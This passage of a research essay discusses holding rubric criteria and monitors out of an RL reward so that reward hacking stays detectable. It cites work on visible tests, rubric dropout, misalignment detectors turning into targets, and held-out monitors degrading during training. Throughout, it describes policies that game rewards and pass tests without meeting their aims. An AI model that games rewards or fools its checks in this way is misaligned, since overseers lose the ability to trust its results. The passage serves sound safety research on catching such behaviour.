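The main objection to the test is that the policy cannot learn from a criterion left out of the reward. Leaving out a near-duplicate should matter little, because the rewarded wording already covers the same thing and can be given the same total weight. Leaving out the different check matters more, because it is also the criterion most likely to block a shortcut if training rewards it.

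Zhao and colleagues found that the loss can be large but isn't inevitable. When they added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 to 9 percentage points for the database, grew by 25 points for the compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that extra tests help when an agent has the ability but lacks the incentive, and can do harm when the task is too difficult.

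The remaining criteria are also imperfect substitutes for a missing one. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* tested how well the other marks predict a mark that the model hasn't seen. Given one reply that met a criterion and another that failed it, the other marks ranked the two correctly only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Holding out a criterion therefore loses more information than it would if the others predicted it well, but the criterion is also more informative as a check.

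Training can still work without much of the rubric. In the same study, a policy trained on half the criteria, chosen at each step for how much they would reveal about the replies, finished within 0.1 points of ordinary training on all of them. A random half did worse, and the same method did better with the full rubric. The policies in *Rubric Dropout* likewise earned about the same reward on the full rubric as policies trained without dropout. A developer who holds back one different check for each of the few most important requirements would remove much less than half of the rubric from training.

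The developer also has to avoid using the held-out checks as a second reward. The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that testing whether a finished model has the aims its developers intended is safer than training it to pass such a test. Training searches for any way to pass, whereas a final test only accepts or rejects the finished model. A weak test still gives little assurance. If 1% of models are sound and those models are twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has only a 2% chance of being sound. Repeatedly changing the training until a model passes would also gradually turn the final test into a target.

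Keeping a check out of the reward may not be enough to keep it reliable. *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, a LessWrong post on preliminary experiments with several kinds of monitor, recommends relying on a held-out measure only if there is evidence or a theoretical reason to expect it to stay reliable during training. For the dose checks, a researcher could look for that evidence using Wang and colleagues' planted biases, planting a bias in the rewarded wording alone, then in both wordings, and seeing whether the held-out checks lag as expected once the gaming begins.
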